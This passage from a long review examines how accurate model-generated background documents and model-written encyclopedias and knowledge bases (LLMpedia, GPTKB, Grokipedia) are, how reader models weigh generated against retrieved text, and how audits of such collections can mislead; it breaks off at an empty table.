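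CONNER also shows that, in the conversations, LLaMA's documents were less factual on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few visits, and that its error rate was higher in longer texts. Worked examples in the prompt made the documents longer, and Chen, Deng and colleagues attribute lower factuality to the added length. With examples, LLaMA's score on Natural Questions fell from 94.2% to 89.0%, although ChatGPT's rose from 83.6% to 86.1%.

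### Which scores go with right answers

Chen, Deng and colleagues say in their abstract that lower factuality does not significantly hinder the final task, and that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes. Their correlations support this for retrieved passages but not for generated documents.

They used Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.22 for factuality and validity means that pairs of questions in which the more factual document has the more valid answer outnumber the opposite pairs by 22% of all the pairs compared. These are the correlations with answer validity on Natural Questions:

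| Source of the document | Factuality | Relevance | Paragraph coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by DPR | 0.04 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| ChatGPT | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.23 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

For all three language models, factuality has the highest correlation with valid answers. In the conversations, the correlation across the models is also higher for factuality (0.24) than for relevance (0.09). The body of the paper likewise reports that factual errors hinder the answers when the text is generated, while poor relevance is more of a problem with retrieved passages.

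The retrieved passages were nearly all factual, so their factuality scores varied too little to correlate with much. This doesn't show what effect false passages would have. For FLAN-T5, answers were less valid when the document was more relevant, perhaps because a false statement that closely matches the question is more misleading than an off-topic one.

None of these correlations is strong, and noise in the scores weakens them. When three annotators rated documents by hand, the factuality score correlated with their ratings at 0.63 to 0.66. The relevance score correlated at only 0.37 to 0.55 on generated text, so relevance may matter more than the tables suggest. Difficult questions could also lead to both false documents and wrong answers, even if the reader ignored the documents.

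Choosing better documents had a modest effect. When Chen, Deng and colleagues sampled five ChatGPT documents per question and kept the one with the best combined score, average helpfulness rose from 0.146 to 0.209, and the share of valid answers rose from 43.5% to 44.3%.

### The fact asked for and the other facts

The claim about small mistakes makes more sense if it refers to where the mistake is. One of the printed examples asks who wrote the song "The Glory of Love". LLaMA's document wrongly calls the clarinettist Benny Goodman a singer but correctly names Billy Hill as the songwriter, and the final answer is right. FLAN-T5's document says that Irving Berlin wrote it, and so does the final answer. An accurate document can also be followed by a wrong answer. For a question about what to call rain, sleet or snow with a high concentration of acids, DPR returned an accurate passage about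 ice pellets, and the reader model answered "icy rain".

Counting the documents with at least one false statement does not distinguish between the two song documents. To predict the effect on answers, an auditor would have to record separately whether the requested fact is right, wrong or missing in each document.

Errors elsewhere in the text may still make the answer less likely to be right. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about each question 100 times. After removing statements that gave away the answer, they used a model with web search to check the remaining facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the remaining facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, which builds questions from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

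Part of that gap must come from the difficulty of the questions, so Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with and without errors on the same question. They plotted one success rate against the other, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. These slopes suggest that errors have a real effect but don't prove it, because some of the success rates rest on as few as ten samples, and that much noise flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect.

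Their simulation of a filter gives a better estimate of how much false side facts lower accuracy. Keeping only reasoning that stated some facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring every stated fact to be true raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the second requirement added 1.4 points. Removing false side facts therefore raised this model's accuracy by just over a point. The effect might differ for a reader working from a separate document.

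### When a generated and a retrieved document disagree

Some systems give the reader both kinds of document, in the hope that each will make up for the other's gaps. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested what happens when the two contradict each other. They built their test set in three steps:

1. For each question, fetch the top-ranked Wikipedia passage of about 100 words, and have a language model write a background document of similar length.
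2. Have the reader answer from each document alone. Keep the question only if both answers appear word for word in their documents.
3. Keep the questions for which exactly one of the two answers matches the answer key.

In one test, GPT-4 both wrote the generated documents and answered the questions. The test kept 1,883 of 12,367 questions from Natural Questions. GPT-4 answered 1,120 of these correctly only from the generated document, and the other 763 correctly only from the retrieved passage. When it answered again with both documents in random order, it got 91.3% of the first group right but only 17.7% of the second. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern.

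One example question asks what the Allies called the German line known as the Siegfried Line in World War I. The retrieved passage correctly gives the Hindenburg Line. The generated document repeats the question almost word for word with "Westwall" as the answer, then says the line was built between 1936 and 1940, long after that war.

Tan and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Agreement with memory.** The reader might favor whatever it already believes. To check, they selected questions on which GPT-4's answer from memory differed from both documents. It still followed the generated document 66% of the time and the retrieved passage 19% of the time, so they conclude that agreement with memory is not the main cause.
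- **Similarity to the question.** Generated documents share more words with the question, even when they are wrong. The preference for them was generally stronger where the difference in similarity was larger. This is only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't get models to write documents that answered the question without resembling it.
- **Completeness.** Retrieval systems cut articles into fixed lengths, often in the middle of a thought. Tan and colleagues cut longer generated documents in the same way and compared them with complete ones of equal length and similar wording. On questions where the generated document was wrong, the share of GPT-3.5's traceable answers that came from it fell from 88% to 74%. Letting the cut text finish its last sentence made almost no difference.

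So completeness explains part of the preference, but the cut documents were still preferred in about three out of four cases. In Llama-2-13B, the same change reduced the share from 80% to 61%.

The 17.7% is easy to overinterpret. It comes from 763 questions, 6% of the original set, and the reader got about 628 of them wrong, or 5% of all the questions. Questions on which the two documents agreed were left out. Because the labels come from exact match, some generated answers marked wrong may be correct but worded differently.

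The low score also doesn't show that giving the reader both documents is a mistake. Tan and colleagues' counts allow a comparison with two simple policies on the same conflicting questions:

| Writer and reader | Always follow the generated document | Always follow the retrieved passage | Actual result with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9% | 39.1% | 61.8% |
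| Llama-2-13B | 51.9% | 48.1% | 55.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.7% | 49.3% | 46.5% |

GPT-4's preference for its own documents worked fairly well, because those documents were right more often than the retrieved passages in this set. But GPT-4 couldn't tell the good documents from the bad. It did only two points better than a rule that ignored retrieval, and Llama-2-7B did worse than that rule.

### Shared mistakes are the most persuasive

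A second experiment seems to contradict the first. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B rewrite 1,000 human-written passages from each of two datasets, then swapped some of the correct answers for plausible false ones. When given one passage by a person and one by a model, the models showed no general preference for their own text, and a passage's correctness strongly influenced the answer. However, in a separate task of rating passages for relevance, Llama clearly favored generated text on Natural Questions.

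The difference may lie in where the false statements came from. Chen, Jin and colleagues substituted a false answer into an accurate passage. In Tan and colleagues' test, the model had written the false answer itself, so it was a mistake the model was prone to make. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that authorship itself matters little. When different methods of shortening or rewriting a passage kept the same amount of answer-bearing content, accuracy was the same whether or not a language model had done the rewriting.

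Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of shared mistakes directly. They gave twelve open models reasoning problems in eight fields, with the most detailed tests on arithmetic. They measured the probability each model assigned to each possible answer without any evidence. Then they showed the model a wrong answer, presented as a user's suggestion or a calculator's output, and recorded whether the model adopted it.

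All nine models tested on arithmetic adopted their own most common wrong answer more often than other wrong answers to the same problem. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion weights adopted theirs 99% of the time, compared with about 65% for the others.

Kawada and Kellis summarize the results in a formula. If q(y) is the probability of answer y before the evidence and p(y) its probability afterwards, then

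p(y) ∝ q(y)^w · e^φ(y)

The term φ is a boost that goes mainly to the proposed answer, and w is the weight of the model's earlier view. On arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose one wrong answer starts out 100 times as probable as another, and the model then sees one of the two proposed. With w = 0.5 and equal boosts, the proposed answer's odds against the correct answer will still be ten times as high if it is the one that started out more probable.

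This also casts some doubt on Tan and colleagues' test of memory, because a single answer from memory doesn't show the model's second choice. If the generated document states that second choice, its answer differs from the one from memory, but the model was already inclined to prefer it to the retrieved passage's answer.

The effect of a wrong suggestion depended on how well the model could do alone. On problems the models would have solved 76% of the time, a wrong answer close to the right one cut their success rate to 22%. On problems they almost never solved, such an answer raised it from 0.4% to 16%, apparently by pointing them in the right direction. If this carries over to background documents, a model that reads its own false document may not lose much accuracy, because it often didn't know the answer anyway. A stronger model that reads a weaker one's documents could lose more.

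Being able to spot an error didn't reliably protect the models either. On one set of logic problems, they correctly rejected invalid answers when asked to judge them, then adopted 93–100% of those same answers when solving the problems. These were bare answers to reasoning problems, which are very different from an encyclopedia-style page. But the result is consistent with what happened with the joke and the satirical article in *Don't Pick a Winner*, and it suggests that newer models still have the problem.

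### Ten documents from one memory

GenRead's larger version gives the reader ten documents, which should reduce the effect of a single false one. If each document had a 4% chance of being false and errors were independent, about 34% of questions would come with at least one false document, but the other nine would nearly always be sound. Fewer than one question in a million would come with six or more false documents.

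Now suppose instead that the model lacks the relevant fact for 5% of questions, writes a false document 80% of the time on those, and makes no errors on the rest. The average is still 4%:

| Share of questions with | Independent errors | Errors on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| at least one false document | 34% | 5.0% |
| six or more false documents out of ten | under 0.0001% | 4.8% |

An audit of single documents can't distinguish the two cases. A vote would remove nearly all the errors in the first case. The second affects fewer questions, but a vote hardly helps there if the false documents agree with each other.

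Real errors are probably closer to the second case, because every document comes from the same weights. Sampling again can help when the model has stored a fact but has trouble recalling it. Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3, so a good deal of stored knowledge can be recovered. But a model that never stored the fact is likely to fail in all ten documents, however much the prompts vary.

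A model with a fixed misconception repeats the same false answer, as when GenRead's documents kept placing the West Bank east of the Jordan. If the model is guessing, its answers are more likely to vary, as when it seems to have named different actors as the judge in *Good Will Hunting*. Disagreement among the ten documents is therefore a useful warning sign that requires no outside source, though agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

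The formula from Kawada and Kellis implies that models give some extra weight to a second document that merely repeats the first, though less than they gave the first. A careful reader would give it none. Ten copies of a mistake should therefore persuade a model more than one copy would. When the model that wrote the documents also reads them, it already leans toward the mistake before it reads any of them.

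A retrieved passage is valuable here because its author's mistakes are less likely to match the model's. One passage that contradicts ten generated documents might be better evidence than all ten together, but the reader has to notice it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven language models had trouble when the texts they were given disagreed. The models consistently favored whichever text came first, so they could easily favor ten generated documents over a correct passage placed after them.

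## Audits of encyclopedias and knowledge bases written from a model's memory

A false document that a model writes to answer one question can make that answer wrong. If someone stores the document in a collection, later searches can return it repeatedly, and a single wrong date can mislead thousands of readers. A reader model that retrieves the document gets no independent check from it if a similar model wrote it. The document's origin may also be unclear, especially once someone has copied the text to another site.

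Errors can also multiply as the collection grows. LLMpedia and GPTKB, two projects that store what models write from memory, both start by asking a model about one subject and then ask it about the names in its answer. If the model has invented one of those names, the project asks it to describe something that doesn't exist.

One clear advantage of storage is that the text stays the same, so people can audit it before anyone uses it, and a correction helps every later reader.

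### LLMpedia

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) describes an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that three models wrote between January and March 2026 without looking anything up. Each model began with an article on Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945. It proposed section headings, wrote the article and marked the names that might deserve their own articles. A filter removed general terms such as "engineer" and merged different names for the same thing, such as Deutschland and Germany. The model then wrote an article on each remaining name and repeated the process. An article's hop count is the number of links between it and the Bush article.

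OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote 120,000 each. Most of the remaining articles came from runs on single topics such as ancient Babylon. Although all three models started from the same subject, Bush, only 7.3% of the subjects in their first 120,000 articles appear in all three collections, so most articles have no second model's version to compare with.

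The abstract speaks of auditing every claim, but that can't refer to the whole encyclopedia. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper on the project's website, puts the public audit at 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects. It worked like this:

1. Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 random GPT-5-mini articles, plus up to 200 from each hop.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims per article, with instructions to skip opinions and vague or hedged statements.
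3. A program searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that nothing else in the article could influence what it found. It looked in Wikipedia and, separately, on other websites.
4. GPT-4.1-nano labelled each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient. It was to choose "refuted" only if the evidence contradicted the claim. If the evidence didn't mention the matter, the label was "insufficient".

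Of the 1,000 random subjects, 567 had a Wikipedia article. On those, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% open. To compare the models, Saeed and Razniewski used subjects that all three had written about and a separate sample from each model's own collection. These are the shares of claims that Wikipedia supported:

| Model | Subjects shared by all three | Sample from the model's own subjects |
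|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1% | 64.5% |

The other published figures imply that Wikipedia refuted 1–2% of GPT-5-mini's claims in these samples and around 4% of the other two models' claims.

Support falls quickly with distance from Bush. For GPT-5-mini, the supported share drops from 94.0% at one hop to 56.0% at six, while the refuted share never exceeds 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main failure is "silence, not error". They think the model still has knowledge of its subjects, but the reference works no longer cover them.

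The figures are equally consistent with many of the open claims being false. Sources will rarely contradict details that a model makes up about an obscure subject, because hardly anyone has written about it. If all the open claims were false, the error rate in the random sample would be 31.7% instead of 1.2%. Kalai and Vempala's theorem suggests that errors should be most common on rare facts, so it would be surprising if the real error rate stayed flat as the subjects became more obscure.

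Saeed and Razniewski compare the 68.4% with the scores above 90% that leading models get on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This comparison is misleading for the same reason. Models lose points on MMLU only for wrong answers, but the 68.4% also excludes claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, which may well be right.

The 1.2% refuted share is also less certain than it looks. One annotator checked 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 with each label, and agreed with 87.9% of them. But the published counts are inconsistent. Agreement on 81.8% of the refuted claims means the annotator labelled 27 of them refuted, yet the annotator's total for that label is given as 24. The check is too small to confirm such a low rate. If the evidence contradicted 3% of the claims labelled supported or insufficient, the refuted share would be about 4%, but the annotator would have seen only about two such claims among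 the 66 checked.

In a separate test of prompts, the judge refuted 4.5% of the claims in 500 articles that GPT-5-mini had written with the same settings. Having the model list what it could recall about the subject before writing lowered this to 3.6%. Allowing it more reasoning raised it to 8.2%, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to extra speculative detail. Earlier experiments showed that written reasoning can help a model recall a single fact, but here it seems to have led the model to add claims beyond what it could recall.

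Claim-level rates can also miss meaningless text. The companion paper mentions that DeepSeek's article on Babylon fell into a repetition loop. A page like that yields few distinct claims, and those may be true.

### Subjects that drop out of the count

The other 433 random subjects had no Wikipedia article, so Saeed and Razniewski relied on websites that met a quality threshold, such as government sites, scientific journals and news agencies. They found usable pages for 311 subjects. On those subjects, the evidence supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and neither supported nor refuted the other 41.8%. These rates exclude the remaining 122 subjects, or 28.2% of the 433.

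Leaving out the 122 subjects probably skews the audit, because they are likely to differ from the other 311. Suppose a model writes about 100 subjects and has invented 20 of them. A search finds pages on 70 of the 80 real subjects and on none of the invented ones. An audit of the 70 would find no invented subjects, although they make up a fifth of the collection. Invented subjects are the most likely to drop out, because nobody else has written about them. Obscure but real subjects drop out too, so the 122 are probably a mixture. The companion paper does warn that a page in LLMpedia is no evidence that its subject exists, and Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that the exclusion favors well-documented subjects.

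The 57.6% would become 41.4% if none of the claims about the 122 missing subjects were true, and 69.6% if all of them were.

A safer method keeps all 1,000 random subjects in the denominator, uses Wikipedia where it has an article and other websites where it doesn't, and counts the missing subjects as open. By that method, the evidence supports about 57% of GPT-5-mini's claims, refutes 1% and leaves 42% open. Searching thoroughly by hand for even 50 of the 122 missing subjects would show roughly how many of the 122 are real.

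### GPTKB: facts without sentences

A knowledge base stores facts as triples, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize), so that a program can look them up, count them and combine them. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, the best-known public knowledge base. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built one called GPTKB entirely from the memory of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

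This knowledge base also started with Vannevar Bush. The model listed facts about him as triples, with instructions to give more facts for well-known subjects. It then identified which objects were names, such as MIT, and listed facts about each of them, but not about dates or numbers. After ten rounds of this, programs merged duplicate relations such as "isA" and "instanceOf". The result had 101 million triples on 2.9 million subjects and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

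Unlike GenRead's prompt, this method lets a model return nothing, and GPT-4o-mini did so for about half of the 5.8 million names it was asked about. It still invented other names. Hu and colleagues found series such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", in which the model kept adding numbers to a name.

Two further versions used stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) obtained 100 million triples on 6.1 million subjects from GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, August 2026) used GPT-5.1 to produce version 2.0, which has 38.4 million triples on 1.6 million subjects. The same team's *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes the website and adds an audit in which the judge did not see the description stored with each subject.

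The table converts the false rates from these audits into numbers of triples:

| Version | Judge | True | False | False triples implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine | 31% | 7% | 7.1 million |
| 1.5 | Machine, 1,000 triples | 75.5% | 19.5% | 19.5 million |
| 1.5 | By hand, 100 triples | 75% | 14% | 14 million |
| 2.0 | Machine, 1,000 triples | 92.8% | 0.5% | 0.2 million |
| 2.0 | By hand, 200 triples | 94.5% | 2.0% | 0.8 million |
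| 2.0 | Machine, no descriptions | 80.0% | 7.7% | 3.0 million |
| 2.0 | Machine, no descriptions, fixed search queries | 79.9% | 19.9% | 7.7 million |

For most of the remaining triples in each row, the judge either found the claim plausible but could not confirm it, or could not reach a decision. In version 1.5, some triples made too little sense to judge, which makes them equivalent to meaningless text in a document.

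Sampling error alone makes these counts uncertain. The hand check of version 2.0 found four false triples in 200, which is consistent with a true rate of 0.8–5.0%, or 300,000 to 1.9 million false triples. The choice of judge affects the counts even more. The highest count in the table for version 2.0 is about 40 times the lowest.

The first two versions show how much the results depend on the labels. Between version 1 and version 1.5, the true share more than doubled, but the false share also rose, from 7% to 19.5%. The stronger model probably did not state nearly three times as many falsehoods. The "plausible" share fell from 61% to 5% at the same time, so the judge was probably labeling more cases true or false.

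### What changed in version 2.0

Going by the machine audits, the false rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5% between versions 1.5 and 2.0. At least four things changed along the way:

- **The model.** GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1 for listing facts.
- **The identity of subjects.** Earlier versions identified a subject by its name, so Munich the city and *Munich* the Steven Spielberg film shared one entry. Version 2.0 gives each its own number and a one-sentence description, and GPT-5.1 sees the description when it lists facts.
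- **The reach.** The model listed facts about roughly one million subjects, far fewer than the 6.1 million in version 1.5. The newer version may therefore contain fewer very obscure ones.
- **The judge.** In version 1, a program searched for the subject and object of each triple and passed the top five results to a judge, and version 1.5 followed the same method. For version 2.0, the judge wrote its own search queries and also saw the description of the subject.

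The last change explains much of the improvement. When three machine judges assessed version 2.0 without descriptions, they largely agreed on the share of true triples (76–84%) but differed widely on the share of false ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, rated 1.7% and 1.4% false. Llama-4-Scout, which had to use fixed queries, rated 19.9% false. Its method is the closest to that used for version 1.5, and its result is almost the same as the 19.5% found then. So there is no good evidence that the false rate fell anywhere near forty-fold.

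The share of true triples probably rose. Without descriptions, machine checks rated 75.5% of triples true for version 1.5 and about 80% for version 2.0. A preliminary hand check of 200 GPT-5.1 triples, also without descriptions, found 83.5% true, compared with 75% in the hand check of version 1.5. These comparisons suggest a gain of roughly five to eight points. Showing the judge a description raises the measured share by another 11 to 13 points.

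Those extra points apply only when people read the descriptions along with the triples. A triple about "Munich" is hard to judge or use if the reader doesn't know which Munich it concerns. Someone who exports only the names and relations should expect results closer to the 80%. GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions too, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions could bias the judge.

The hand check also has limits. One author of the paper labelled all 200 triples and judged 94.5% true. A second author relabelled 100 of them, agreed with the first on 90, and judged 90% true. Some of the labels are debatable, such as the annotator's decision to mark as false a triple that gives unemployment as the main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, a book by the economist John Hicks.

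Checking triples one at a time also misses errors that appear only when a program counts the triples. If a knowledge base lists Germany under several names, each statement that it belongs to the eurozone is true, but the count of members is too high. Hu and colleagues found that identifying subjects by name alone gave the eurozone 365 members. Version 2.0 gives 30, and the real number is 21.

When the system merged a new name into an existing entry with a different name, it was wrong in 9 of 100 sampled cases. It also wrongly merged two noblewomen who were both called Eleonora Gonzaga but lived a century apart, so a program that looks up one could get facts about the other.

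### How accurate a knowledge base has to be

Builders of knowledge bases have traditionally aimed for very high accuracy. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) attribute part of the success of YAGO, a knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia, to its validated accuracy of over 95%. They also cite a report that Google did not put its Knowledge Vault into production partly because its accuracy fell short of 99%.

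A few percentage points of accuracy matter when a program combines several facts. If an answer needs three triples and their errors are independent, the answer is right 97% of the time if 99% of triples are correct, 86% if 95% are correct, and 43% at the 75.5% measured for version 1.5.

In its own hand check of 200 triples, GPTKB 2.0 was 94.5% accurate, close to YAGO's standard of 95%. The interval is 90.4–96.9%, so the sample is too small to show whether the true figure is above or below 95%. GPTKB 2.0 is well below the Knowledge Vault's target.

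YAGO's standard is of little use unless everyone uses the same denominator. Saeed and Razniewski also report what they call precision, which leaves out open claims and divides the number of supported claims by the total number of supported and refuted claims. For the random LLMpedia sample on Wikipedia, precision is 97.1%, which would meet the standard, but only 68.4% of claims are supported, which would be far below it.

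Accuracy can also be very low for some relations even when the average is high. Veseli and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million statements to Wikidata at about 90% accuracy if it kept only its more confident answers. People who checked samples of these found that 92% of the statements about the language a work is written in were correct, but only 24% of those about who owns something. At 90% accuracy, about 2.7 million of the added statements would be wrong, so it would make more sense to accept some relations and reject others.

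Human-written reference works can be more accurate than generated ones, at least in fields that people watch closely. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) compared Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found 99.7% of the information accurate, although only 84% complete. This is a high standard for a generated medical encyclopedia to meet, but it is little evidence of how accurate Wikipedia's obscure articles are.

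Generated knowledge bases are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Hu and colleagues cite an older estimate that each triple in a hand-built knowledge base costs $2 to $6, while version 1.5 of their generated knowledge base cost $14,136 for 100 million triples. But at one minute per triple, a person would need about 320 working years to check version 2.0. Its triples also have no references. The website shows how the system chose between possible subjects but gives no evidence that a fact is true.

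### Grokipedia draws on more than memory

Grokipedia, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the model-written encyclopedia that most people are likely to come across. It launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026).

xAI has not disclosed how it produces them, but there is strong evidence that it uses retrieval. According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, Musk said that xAI had its Grok chatbot go through the top million Wikipedia articles, research the rest of the internet, and correct and expand them. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found passages identical to Wikipedia's. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that articles are often almost entirely lifted from Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski even found one that contained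 traces of the model calling external tools. An audit of Grokipedia is therefore not a test of a model's memory alone.

Saeed and Razniewski ran such an audit in February 2026. They took 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects that Grokipedia also covers, had GPT-5-mini write LLMpedia articles on them, and checked up to ten claims from each article:

| | Grokipedia | LLMpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 79.1% | 86.0% |
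| Refuted by Wikipedia | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Supported by other websites | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| Refuted by other websites | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Average length in words | 7,376 | 2,016 |

The gap in support may be due to length. Grokipedia's articles were nearly four times as long as LLMpedia's and longer than Wikipedia's own, so they probably contained more details that Wikipedia leaves out. The difference in the share of refuted claims is harder to explain this way, because checks against other websites gave similar results to checks against Wikipedia. Longer articles also contain more false claims at the same error rate. If an article makes one claim every 20 words and the refuted rates hold throughout, the average Grokipedia article has between six and seven false claims and the average LLMpedia article has about one.

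Retrieval introduced its own errors. Saeed and Razniewski found an article that confused a politician with a basketball player and another that blended three people into one. A search for a name can easily return pages about someone else. In *Grokipedia* (2025), Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several inaccuracies in the encyclopedia's first release to bad sources. He considered most of the errors minor, such as wrong emphasis or a plausible but wrong inference. The Journal, an Irish news site, found a more serious error in which Grokipedia gave a completely different name for the man charged over a 2023 knife attack in Dublin. A claim-level audit would give this error the same weight as a wrong release date.

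References should make such errors easier to find. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) counts 20.5 citations per 1,000 words in Grokipedia and 24.0 in Wikipedia, using data from September 2026 on 200 core topics. Academic and news sources make up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* reports that some Grokipedia articles cite conversations with the Grok chatbot, so a reader who follows those references finds only more generated text.

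Audits of facts don't detect slant either. Grokipedia and Wikipedia both correctly report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion law in 2019, but Grokipedia introduces him as "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos used a program to rate how conservative the author seems in each encyclopedia's biographies of 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress. The rating rose about twice as steeply with the politician's own conservatism in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. This is only suggestive, because the program can't distinguish taking sides from describing someone's positions. But Saeed and Razniewski deliberately produced a similar effect by telling models to write as a left-leaning, neutral or conservative author. The vocabulary changed on contested topics, while precision differed by at most 3.6 points.

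The February audit may no longer describe the site. Koch and Posztos mention an apparent partial rewrite in March, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found version 0.2 much less wordy than the version earlier studies examined. The audit also covered only heavily edited subjects, which have plenty of good sources, so the rates could be worse elsewhere.

### When other models use the text

Other AI systems already cite Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos, drawing on an article in *Lawfare*, put the total at about 356,000 citations by March 2026. That is a small share of all citations. The marketing firm Profound estimates that Grokipedia receives one or two of every 10,000 citations in ChatGPT, according to the business news site Storyboard18. Storyboard18 also reports counts from the search analytics company Ahrefs, which found references to Grokipedia in about 8,600 Gemini answers and 7,700 from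 Microsoft Copilot, but in only two from Perplexity. None of these figures measure how many answers repeated an error.

Mistakes are harder to correct on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, where anyone who notices one can usually fix it. Grokipedia's readers can only suggest edits, which Grok is supposed to review, and according to the *Lawfare* article, those reviews stopped around April 2026. A false statement may therefore remain available for other systems to retrieve even after someone has reported it.

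Stored text can also become training data, so a later model could learn the wrong name in the Dublin case from Grokipedia and repeat it. Gizmodo connects Grokipedia to model collapse, the decline in quality that researchers have found when models train increasingly on other models' output. Ilia Shumailov, one of those researchers, told the site that models first get worse on "minority data". Errors are most likely in rare facts, for which a generated encyclopedia may be the only source.

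About 37% of the subjects in GPTKB 2.0 are not in Wikidata, and a web search for some of them might find little besides GPTKB's own pages. A future audit that accepted those pages as evidence would be checking the model's statements against themselves. Saeed and Razniewski blocked Wikipedia, its mirrors and the AI search engine Perplexity from their web evidence, but their default rule accepts unlisted .org sites, and GPTKB is at gptkb.org. There is no sign that this affected their results. Auditors could avoid the problem by blocking known generated collections and, for older subjects, accepting only pages from before those collections went online.

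## Whether generated documents can replace retrieved evidence

The argument for doing without retrieval rests on four premises:

1. Generated documents contain the answer at least as often as retrieved passages do.
2. Few generated documents contain errors.
3. Those errors rarely spoil the answer.
4. Retrieval supplies nothing else that the user needs.

Generated documents can replace retrieved evidence in general only if all four conditions hold, though they may replace it for some kinds of question even if one condition fails for others. The argument for replacement is strongest on how often generated documents contain the answer and weakest on what else retrieval provides.

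### How often the document contains the answer

Yu and colleagues compared GenRead with the dense retriever DPR. These are their recall figures, in percent:

| Questions | DPR, 1 passage | GenRead, 1 document | DPR, 10 passages | GenRead, 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.2 | 69.6 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| WebQuestions | 45.4 | 54.5 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 48.0 | 74.5 | 70.9 |

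With one document, GenRead outperforms retrieval on all three datasets. With ten, it falls behind on Natural Questions, and with twenty, it trails by five points on that dataset (74.5% to 79.5%). Extra documents from the same model add less because they tend to repeat each other.

GenRead's one-document lead on Natural Questions also depends on the prompt. The figures in the table come from prompts with worked examples from the training set. With random sampling instead, the first document contained the answer for only 40.1% of the questions, a smaller share than DPR's first passage did. The comparison in the table is still reasonable because DPR was also trained on that set.

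Generated documents are easier to read than retrieved ones, an advantage that recall doesn't measure. For the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", DPR returned a passage saying that the ancient Olympic Games took place at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia. InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia. Both texts contain the answer, but the retrieved one doesn't say that Zeus was the city's patron god. On TriviaQA questions for which both kinds of document contained the answer, the reader model got 86.8% right from generated documents and at most 83.7% from retrieved ones. On Natural Questions the difference was only about one point.

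High recall is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In *Bridging Semantic Gaps in RAG through Generated Context Knowledge Fusion*, Du, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to favor documents that contain the accepted answer over those that don't. On test questions, the average score for containing the answer rose by 15 to 18 points. Some of that gain may come from better recall of stored facts, but Du and colleagues acknowledge that the training may only reward documents for containing the right string.

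Writing more documents raises the chance that at least one leads to the right answer, but the user can't tell which one. In *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models wrote both the search queries and the search results from memory. With 1,024 attempts per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer at least once on 81.2% of TriviaQA questions, almost the same as a Llama model with 70 billion weights (81.4%). Fan and colleagues found that voting among the attempts doesn't reliably pick the right answer.

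### What the readers scored

The results that first made replacement look attractive date from 2022. Yu and colleagues trained a reader with 3 billion weights on ten documents per question and reported these exact-match scores, in percent:

| Source of the ten documents | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
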